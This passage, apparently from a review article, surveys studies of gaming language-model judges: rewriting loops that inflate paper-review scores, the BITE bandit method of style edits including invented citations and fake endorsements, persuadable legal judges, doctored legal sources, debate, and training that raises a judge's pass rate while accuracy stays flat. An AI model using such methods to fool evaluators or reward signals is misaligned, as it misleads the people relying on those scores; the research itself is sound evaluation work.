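| Optimized against | Reviewed by Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

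The average gain was 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model the loop had targeted, and 0.88 when it was another model. Sonnet 4 was the easiest to influence. Papers optimized against Sonnet 4.5 gained more when Sonnet 4 reviewed them than when Sonnet 4.5 did. For papers optimized against GPT-5-mini, the gain was close to zero when Sonnet 4.5 was the reviewer.

The study doesn't report its sample size, but it may have been tiny, because all nine gains are multiples of one fifteenth after rounding, as they would be with five papers and three reviews of each. The gain for Sonnet 4 against itself is also much higher than the 1.47 points in the main experiment, so these papers were probably not typical. The table is decent evidence that some of the effect transfers, but not of how much.

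Transfer between reviewing forms looked stronger. With Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, papers optimized for the ICLR form gained 1.20 points on its scale from 1 to 10. They gained 0.60 points on the NeurIPS form and 0.53 on the ICML form, both of which run from 1 to 6. The gains are similar, at 11% to 13% of each scale's length. However, these figures come from the same small sample, and the reviewing model stayed the same.

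### Where the gains leveled off

Yang and colleagues report that most of the improvement came in the first few rounds of rewriting. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as a single dataset or no test under real conditions, ratings leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

A paper with serious experimental gaps could therefore rise from a clear reject to a narrow one, but usually not to a 6, which would favor acceptance. The two Claude reviewers' final ratings averaged 5.27 and 5.42. GPT-5-mini's averaged 6.03, but had started at 5.12.

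The plateau suggests that the evidence in a paper still limited its score. The risk is greatest for papers that start close to the threshold, because a one-point gain can change the recommendation.

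## Learning which style edits a judge rewards

The loops described so far let the attacker model choose how to reword a text. BITE, short for bias exploration and exploitation, restricts it to eight kinds of style edit and uses the judge's scores to learn which kind to try next. Yang and colleagues present the method in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, mainly as a way to raise the scores of chatbot answers. They took the eight edits from earlier research on biases in language-model judges.

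| Edit | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds redundant sentences |
| Markdown | Adds light formatting, such as bold text or a header |
| JSON | Turns the text into labeled data fields |
| Emoji | Adds an emoji |
| Sentiment | Makes the tone cheerful |
| Distraction | Works in a related but irrelevant detail |
| Authority | Adds a citation of an invented book |
| Bandwagon | Adds a claim that many others endorse the answer |

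### A contextual bandit

The method for choosing among the edits comes from research on "bandit" problems, which take their name from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. Each pull uses up a turn but gives some information about that machine's payouts, so the gambler must balance exploring untested machines against exploiting the best one found so far. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets a clue before each pull about which machine is likely to pay.

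BITE uses LinUCB, an algorithm that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. In BITE, LinUCB chooses among the eight edits based on the question and the current answer, and its reward is the change in the judge's score.

BITE keeps a pool of up to three answers, which at first contains only the original. Each round has five steps:

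1. The loop picks an answer from the pool at random. This is the parent.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the parent into a list of numbers, the context.
3. LinUCB picks an edit, and a small helper model applies it to the parent.
4. The judge scores the new answer. The reward is this score minus the parent's stored score.
5. LinUCB updates its estimates. The new answer joins the pool, and if the pool now holds four answers, the lowest-scoring one drops out.

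A run lasts 25 rounds. When the judge gives scores, each round takes one query, plus one at the start for the original answer. Pairwise tests take two queries per round because the judge sees each pair in both orders.

In round t, LinUCB picks the edit b with the highest value of

xₜᵀθ̂_b + α√(xₜᵀA_b⁻¹xₜ)

Here xₜ is the context, and θ̂_b is a list of weights, one for each number in the context. The product xₜᵀθ̂_b is the weighted sum of these numbers, which is the predicted reward of edit b. The matrix A_b records the contexts in which the loop has already tried that edit, and A_b⁻¹ is its inverse. The square root is large when the loop has rarely tried the edit on similar answers, so the second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and the constant α sets its size.

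LinUCB starts with A_b as the identity matrix and a running total v_b at zero. After a round with reward rₜ, it updates these values only for the edit it used, adding xₜxₜᵀ to A_b and rₜxₜ to v_b. It then sets θ̂_b = A_b⁻¹v_b.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a chatbot's answer about removing a carpet stain has a score of 6, and the loop can choose from three edits. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the context be the single number 1 and α be 1. The formula becomes v/A + √(1/A), and every edit starts with A = 1 and v = 0.

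In round 1, all three edits have a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of 1, so each has a value of 1. LinUCB breaks the tie arbitrarily and picks Markdown. The formatted answer scores 7, so the reward is 1. For Markdown, A rises to 2 and v to 1, which gives a predicted reward of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.71.

In round 2, the loop happens to pick the formatted answer as the parent. Markdown now has the highest value, so the helper adds more formatting. The judge gives the result a 6, and the reward is −1. For Markdown, A rises to 3 and v falls back to 0.

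| Edit | Before round 1 | Before round 2 | Before round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 0 + 0.58 = 0.58 |
| Verbosity | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Emoji | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Round 3 will therefore try one of the other two edits. The answers in the pool score 7, 6 and 6, so the best score is still 7.

The reward depends on the parent's score as well as the edit. If the parent scored 7 by luck, the second edit was wrongly penalized. This will happen often, because the pool favors high-scoring answers, and some of those scored high by luck.

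### Gains by judge

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on questions from two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto. They compared it with PAIR and TAP, the jailbreak searches from red-teaming, and gave each method 25 interactions. The table shows the average score gains.

| Judge | BITE | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 1.28 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 1.86 | 0.87 |
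| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

BITE had the largest gain with every judge, though its lead over PAIR was small with DeepSeek-R1. The comparison favors BITE because it starts with a list of known biases that the other two methods would have to discover. The 25-query budget also puts TAP at a disadvantage. Without pruning, its standard tree produces 4, 16 and 40 prompts in the first three rounds, so it would run out of queries early in the third.

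The paper describes these as gains of one to two points on a nine-point scale, but the averages probably also include pairwise tests, in which a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1 (or −2 to +2 on Arena-Hard). In a separate experiment with the Qwen judge, BITE gained 2.69 points in pointwise tests and 1.42 in pairwise ones. Those figures average 2.06, close to the 2.01 in the table. If the table does mix the formats, it understates the gains on the nine-point scale.

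Lucky scores have the opposite effect, inflating the reported result. The ablations report the best score so far, and the paper doesn't mention rescoring after selection. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as in the example for Kaneko's search, luck alone could add about 1.2 points to the highest of 26 scores.

### How much the learning adds

Three simpler methods help to show where the gain comes from. The first is a single rewrite for clarity. The second repeats that rewrite for 25 rounds, with the same pool as BITE. The third is BITE with edits chosen at random instead of by LinUCB. The table shows average gains in the pointwise tests, separately for objective questions, which have a factual answer, and subjective ones.

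| Method | AlpacaEval, objective | AlpacaEval, subjective | Arena-Hard, objective | Arena-Hard, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated rewriting | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random edits | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

Random edits achieved 96% to 98% of BITE's gain, and a single rewrite achieved about half. Learning which edits to use mattered slightly more in pairwise tests, where random edits achieved 87% to 92% of the gain.

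Yang and colleagues take the large gains on objective questions as proof that style can distort a judge's scoring of correctness. But the objective answers had more room to improve. Their scores rose by 3.82 on average on a scale that ends at 9, so their average must have started at 5.18 or lower. The study also doesn't report whether rewriting corrected any mistakes.

The same pattern appeared in a test using MLR-Bench (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI agents write machine-learning papers and a judge rates them from 1 to 10.

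| Judge | Original | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, random edits raised the score by 1.64 points and BITE raised it by 1.96. Random edits produced 84% to 92% of BITE's gain with every judge except o3-mini, whose scores hardly changed under any method.

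Most of the gain therefore comes from trying varied edits and keeping the versions that score highest. Even with random edits, the pool adapts to the judge because it drops the versions the judge scores low. LinUCB has little chance to add more. It must estimate 384 weights for each of eight edits, one for each number the embedding model produces, and it starts afresh with every question. In 25 rounds, it tries each edit about three times on average. By contrast, LinUCB's original test at Yahoo used a dataset of more than 33 million events.

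The uncertainty bonus depends only on which edits the loop has tried and in which contexts, so it would shrink in the same way if the judge's scores were random. The paper nevertheless cites the shrinking bonus as direct evidence that the algorithm learns.

It's also unclear whether the loop edited papers or reviews in the paper-review test. The main text describes a threat to peer review in which authors inflate the scores of their submissions, but according to the appendix, the task was to restyle an initial review of each paper. If the loop edited reviews, the results don't show that restyling a paper raises its score.

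### What the regret theorem guarantees

LinUCB assumes that an edit's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. A language-model judge's scores are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. The context also leaves out the answer's current score, which matters because an answer that already has a 9 can't gain anything. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a theorem that allows the linear model to be wrong.

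The theorem concerns regret, the total reward a method loses by not choosing the best edit in every round. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds is at most on the order of

dK√T + ζdKT

where d is the length of the context, K is the number of edits, and ζ is the typical error of the linear model, which the proof assumes the attacker knows. If the model is exactly right, ζ is zero, and the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. If the model is wrong by a fixed amount, the second term grows as fast as the number of rounds. The average regret may then never shrink, however long the loop runs.

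This problem affects the algorithm as well as the proof. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) studies a related setting where one linear formula covers all the options. It shows that any algorithm with the best possible guarantee for linear rewards can fail badly when a single option departs from the formula. Such an algorithm soon stops trying options that look poor, even if one of them is in fact the best. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a proof that a loss proportional to the model's error times the number of rounds is unavoidable in the standard setting. When the departures from linearity are large, Ghosh and colleagues recommend ignoring the context, which for BITE would mean tracking one average reward per edit.

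The theorem also defines the best edit by the linear part of the reward rather than the judge's actual scores, so missing an edit that works well for reasons outside the linear model doesn't count as regret. Low regret doesn't guarantee a high final score either, since an edit with a small immediate reward could prepare the answer for a better one later.

For a run of 25 rounds, the guarantee is too loose to rule out any possible result, even if the linear model is right. With noise on the scale of half a point, the theorem's full formula gives an upper limit on regret of more than 70,000 points, but a run can lose at most 400 because each reward lies between −8 and +8. The case for BITE therefore rests on the experiments.

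### Whether the edits preserved the meaning

Yang and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning, which they checked with two automatic measures but no human raters. First, GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit kept the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Verbosity and JSON edits scored 1.00, bandwagon edits 0.94, sentiment edits 0.89 and authority edits 0.72. Second, they compared embeddings of the original and final answers and found an average similarity of 0.92 on AlpacaEval and 0.91 on Arena-Hard, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

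Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so an answer with an invented citation can have an embedding very similar to the original's. GPT-5's high rating for bandwagon edits is harder to accept, because these edits can add a false claim about how other evaluators rated the answer. Such a claim is close to prompt injection, since it is directed at the judge and is irrelevant to the question.

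Authority and bandwagon edits change the content of a response. Any gain from them is a judge exploit, because a careful evaluator would lower the score on discovering that a source or endorsement was made up. Rerunning BITE without these two edits would show how much of the gain depends on false statements.

### A style profile for each judge

To find out which styles each judge favored, the researchers fitted a regression to the answers from all the runs against it:

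Δs = β₀ + β₁Δf₁ + β₂Δf₂ + … + ε

Δs is the change in score from the original answer, and each Δf is the change in one measurable feature, such as length, reading difficulty or the number of emojis. Each coefficient β estimates how much the score changes with that feature when the others stay the same. β₀ is a constant, and ε is the part of Δs that the features don't explain. The coefficients form the judge's profile.

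Longer answers and more italics went with higher scores from all five judges. More special characters went with higher scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B but lower scores from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These are correlations, and some features change together. For example, an edit that adds a tangent also makes the answer longer, so the coefficient for length may partly reflect the content of the added text.

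The preference for length may not extend to stronger judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges on answers with and without elaboration that added no content. Five cheap judges strongly favored the elaborate answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no preference, although the test of Opus was very small. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward the shorter answers. Obvious padding lowered scores in a separate test, so the cheap judges were rewarding apparent substance.

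If judges have different profiles, an answer tuned to one should gain less with another. Yang and colleagues took the answers that had succeeded with one judge and had the other judges score them. Success rates were low, and they depended on which judge the answers were tuned to and which one scored them. Answers tuned to Qwen3-235B transferred relatively well, but few answers tuned to other judges succeeded with Qwen. Transferred answers succeeded most often with DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that models trained on Qwen's output may have inherited its preferences, but they didn't test this.

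Some of the apparent loss in transfer may be due to chance. The test includes only answers that succeeded with the original judge, so that judge's success rate is 100% by definition. If it scored the same answers again, some would probably fail. Comparing the other judges' success rates with this second rate would be a fairer way to measure how specific the edits are to the original judge.

### Correcting for length and headers

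One defense is to estimate how much of a score comes from style and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced such a correction for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It added length and counts of headers, bold text and lists to the statistical model behind the rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

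Yang and colleagues adapted the method to BITE. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's score from simple style features, then subtracted style's predicted contribution from each score. They also tried a non-linear version with more features. The table shows BITE's average gain in pointwise tests.

| Benchmark | No correction | Linear correction | Non-linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
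| AlpacaEval | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| Arena-Hard | 2.41 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

The correction removed almost none of the gain on AlpacaEval and about a tenth of it on Arena-Hard. The researchers conclude that BITE exploits subtler biases than these features capture. This is plausible for a cheerful tone or a false endorsement, which barely affect length or headers. But it doesn't explain why correcting for length did so little when all five profiles showed a preference for length.

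The difference may arise because the profile regression compares each edited answer with its own original, while the correction regression predicts absolute scores across many questions, where differences in answer quality can hide the effect of style. Style corrections also cannot remove scores that are high by chance.

In their study of fifteen judges, Xu and colleagues prove a more basic limit for pairwise comparisons. Suppose each text has an unknown quality q and a fixed style feature x, and the judge's preference for that feature is c. The comparisons depend only on the combined appeal q + cx. Adding δx to every text's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate quality from style. Correcting for style therefore requires an assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to the feature. Showing the judge the same content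 in two styles solves the problem because both versions have the same quality, which cancels out.

Removing the style worked much better than correcting for it. When a model rewrote every answer in a plain style before judging, BITE's gain fell from 2.20 to 0.38 points on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. This is the best evidence in the study that most of the gain came from style, although the rewritten answers were also scored afresh, which would have removed any gain from lucky scores. The rewriting also lowered the original answers' scores on Arena-Hard by 0.64 points.

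## Opposing parties before a language-model judge

Each loop described so far revises one text while everything else the judge reads stays fixed. In a legal dispute, the other party also argues its case, and the judge has to choose between the two. An opponent can expose a weak claim that the judge would have missed, but may also have revised its own text to suit the judge.

### How much the advocate matters

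In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much a judge's decision depends on who argues each side. They used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, which suggests that a competent lawyer could decide either way.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words, five from the facts alone and five from the facts and a summary of the arguments in the real case. In each trial, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. The study ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

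The advocates argued randomly chosen sides, so each would win about half its trials if the judge ignored the arguments. The study measures persuadability as the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 0.25.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

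Swapping the two advocates changes a party's chance of winning by twice p. If the stronger advocate wins 60% of trials, a party wins 60% of the time on average with that advocate and 40% against it, a difference of 20 percentage points. But chance inflates the averages of p, because the formula counts a lead by either advocate as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would still have an average p of about 0.04.

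A low p can also mean that the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest p, but reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of trials. The same reversal changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's decision in only 11% of trials, which randomness could explain. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict about 92% of the time in one setting, so two runs could differ in up to 15% of cases.

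In a one-sided test that separated firm judges from confused ones, the judges first decided each case without arguments, then again after reading only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, both with their larger reasoning budgets, while GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 82%. When the conversation also included the judge's first decision, Claude's rate rose to 55%, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. As with the essays, the conversation around a text can affect the verdict as much as the text does.

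### What made an argument win

The legal content of the arguments seems to have had some effect on who won. In eight comparisons, an advocate that had seen a summary of the real arguments competed against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only one difference was statistically significant. This part of the effect is no cause for concern, because a good judge should respond to better legal points.

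Suttle and Lillis also had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The judges may have responded to features that the graduates didn't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their preferences are a weak standard for assessing the judges.

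The side that made more points won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. An attacker model would therefore have to learn each judge's preference for more or fewer points separately, much as BITE learns which edits a judge rewards.

Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose. Advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so a weaker case may explain the worse results. The study can't separate the persuasive effect of content from that of form.

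The advocates never saw the judge's response or the opposing argument. The results show how much a change of author can shift the judge's decisions without a rewriting loop.

### Altered legal sources

Advocates also cite authorities, and a judge has to decide whether to trust them. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one law repeals another. Models answered from memory, with the correct legal texts, and with altered versions. The altered versions had different dates, scope or logical relations between provisions, but never stated the wrong answer outright.

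| Model | From memory | Correct texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With altered texts, most of the models scored below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among the four options, so the texts led them to particular wrong answers. This happened even though the prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that looked misleading. The study altered the sources that the models reasoned from, not their chains of reasoning.

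Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models yield more readily to false authority. The evidence is weak, because the two GPT-OSS models did equally badly and the larger of two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller. They also conclude that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models scored lower on altered medical texts than on altered legal ones.

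A careful lawyer who was given a doctored statute and couldn't look up the original might be misled too. In a real dispute, an opponent would have a reason to check the original, but this experiment had no opponent.

### Debate and the truth

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that optimizing for a judge can help the judge reach the truth. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. In a debate, two models that had read the story each defended one answer for three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

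| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The language-model judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% it would get by always believing a single advocate. The human figures come from 21 trained annotators, who were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

The researchers made the advocates more persuasive in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the advocate wrote N versions of a speech, and a preference model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. In critique-and-refinement, another model wrote several critiques of a draft, the preference model picked the most helpful one, and the advocate used it to revise the speech. Best-of-N sampling worked better than critique-and-refinement.

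More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advocates made it less accurate. To explain the debate result, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. One rating, Eᶜ, measures its success when defending correct answers, and the other, Eᴵ, when defending incorrect ones. When two copies of the same model debate, these ratings predict that the judge will be right with probability

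1 / (1 + 10^((Eᴵ − Eᶜ)/400))

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two sides' ratings. If the correct side is 100 points ahead, the judge is right 64% of the time. Adding 100 points to both sides leaves that accuracy unchanged, but adding 150 to the correct side and 100 to the incorrect side widens the gap to 150 points and raises accuracy to 70%. In a tournament among 20 debaters, the gap was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

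For single advocates, optimization helped wrong answers more than correct ones. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, which left more room to improve their defense of incorrect answers.

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without this check, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The result therefore applies best to disputes with evidence that can be checked, such as the signed move-in report in the deposit case.

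### Later tests of debate

Later results are mixed, especially when the judge has access to the same material as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

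The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so guessing again would also have raised its accuracy. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final difference of 9 points could easily be due to chance.

In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate's benefits for people don't reliably carry over to weaker models.

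Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify a condition that might explain such differences. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's decisions, and the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than without the critic.

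In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

### Repeated rewriting is rare

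*ASP2LJ* (2025) comes closer than the other two-sided experiments to giving each party a rewriting loop. It simulates Chinese court cases in which a model argues for each side. During practice cases, an evaluator model scores each argument from 0 to 15 for its use of law, logic and depth, and adds comments. The lawyer models revise their arguments over three rounds, and the highest-scoring version goes forward. *ASP2LJ* then uses the best and worst versions to train the lawyer models.

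On 120 rare cases, removing this process lowered the judge's accuracy in naming the criminal charge from 85.0% to 82.3%. The study compares the judge's decisions with those of real courts. It doesn't report whether either side won more often, so it can't show whether the two sides' gains canceled out.

The table shows how far each experiment went in optimizing the text that the judge read.

| Experiment | Optimization |
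|---|---|
| Suttle and Lillis | None; one argument per side |
| Molfetta and colleagues | None; altered sources, no opposing parties |
| Khan and colleagues | Selection among drafts, sometimes revision after a critique |
| Carro and colleagues | None; three speeches per side |
| Elasky and colleagues | None; a solution, a critique and rebuttals |
| *ASP2LJ* | Repeated revision using scores and comments, then training |

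In each round of a debate, a debater adds a speech to the record, whereas each round of a rewriting loop replaces the draft before the judge makes its final decision.

No test was found in which a party's model revised a submission to an AI arbitrator or mediator over several rounds, but simulations of such proceedings exist. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes one, AgentMediation, which models a civil mediation in five stages. The reported findings from AgentMediation concern group behavior, such as polarization and superficial agreement, not the effect of revising a submission.

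### When both sides run a loop

Suppose the landlord in the deposit case also starts a rewriting loop. If both statements become more convincing by the same amount, the tenant's chance of winning stays the same, as in the Elo formula. Both parties will have paid for queries just to keep the same odds. The tenant also faces a changing opponent, since a draft that beats the landlord's current statement may lose to the next one.

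Researchers have measured only indirectly whether the two sides' gains cancel out. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both debaters used the same optimization, and the gains didn't fully cancel because the correct side benefited more. Nobody seems to have tested this with repeated rewriting, or in disputes as evenly balanced as the split appeal cases.

If the landlord can run more queries than the tenant, that advantage may decide the case. The abstract searches showed that more queries can raise scores when only one side runs a rewriting loop, but no one has measured the effect of unequal query budgets when both sides run one. There is better evidence on unequal ability. Suttle and Lillis found that the choice of advocate model could shift decisions a lot, and in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, the underlying model predicted success better than the optimization method did.

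An advantage over one opponent may also disappear against another. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates litigants who choose procedural moves, such as requesting documents or offering a settlement, before a judge that follows preset probabilities. One strategy, trained against a simple hand-written opponent, had the highest win rate in one evaluation, 74%. When all four strategies played one another, it had an advantage only over the opponent it had trained against. The simulation involved no rewriting, but a loop that tests its drafts against a single version of the opposing statement could overfit in the same way.

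Rebuttal might expose weak claims. If the tenant's loop describes gouges in the wall as "ordinary wear", the landlord can point the judge to the photographs. An experiment by Elasky and colleagues supports this idea for problems with checkable answers, but the first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model's verdicts to train a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. When they trained the solver alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they trained the critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. Another round of debate made up for weakening the judge further, so rebuttals may matter more in training than in a single decision.

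*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied training over many problems rather than the rewriting of one text. It also cites a closer parallel to rewriting, a 2026 experiment by Gould and others that selected among several outputs instead of training. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic began writing much longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a real mistake.

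## Training against a judge when the right answers are known

Kenton and colleagues used a judge's verdicts on many answers to train the solver that wrote them. Training changes the solver's weights, which a rewriting loop never does, so whatever the judge rewards can carry over to the solver's answers to new questions.

Most of these experiments use problems with known answers, so researchers can measure how much of a judge's approval is mistaken. This is much harder to measure with essays and abstracts.

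### The hidden-answer audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou applied this idea to grade-school mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters both wrote the answers and judged them. Training had two iterations of four steps each:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The judge reads the question, the working and the final answer, but has no reference answer. It gives a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a pass.
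3. A program pairs a passing answer with a failing answer to the same question.
4. A training method called direct preference optimization adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the passing answer and less likely to write the failing one.

Zhou then had the model answer 1,319 separate test questions. The judge marked the answers as usual, while a program compared each final answer with the correct one. Neither the model nor the judge saw the correct answers, which had no influence on the training.

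The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 across three runs. Accuracy, the share of answers that were correct, stayed at about 0.20.

### A ceiling on the gap

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The answers that pass are the correct ones it didn't reject plus the wrong ones it accepted:

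pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer (f = 1) and rejects no correct ones (m = 0). It then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong.

Accuracy in Zhou's experiment was 0.20, so the gap could not exceed 0.80. It grew from 0.52 to 0.74. By the end, the judge accepted correct answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Combined with the pass rate, this means the judge accepted about 93% of wrong answers (f ≈ 0.93) and rejected about 1% of correct ones (m ≈ 0.01). The formula then gives a gap of 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01, which is again about 0.74.

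The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any judge. It limits how much inflation is possible but doesn't predict how much will occur. Zhou repeated the training with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging its own answers, and audited them on a slightly easier set of 128 questions.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
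| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The largest model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it got more answers right. Its gap was still 87% of the ceiling, compared with 76% for the smallest model.

### Ruling out other explanations

Zhou reran the training with true correctness as the reward, to test whether the method caused the inflation regardless of the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the inflation didn't appear, so the judge's verdicts were responsible.

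The trained model might also have found a quirk of its own judge. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges from other developers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% before training to 57% after it for a Llama judge, and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the writer, accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The effect on Llama was fairly small, but neither using a judge from a different developer nor using a larger one removed the problem. Training a Qwen model against a Llama judge from the start still left a gap of 0.40.

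The effect appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model trained on its own verdicts, and the answers became longer in only those three runs.

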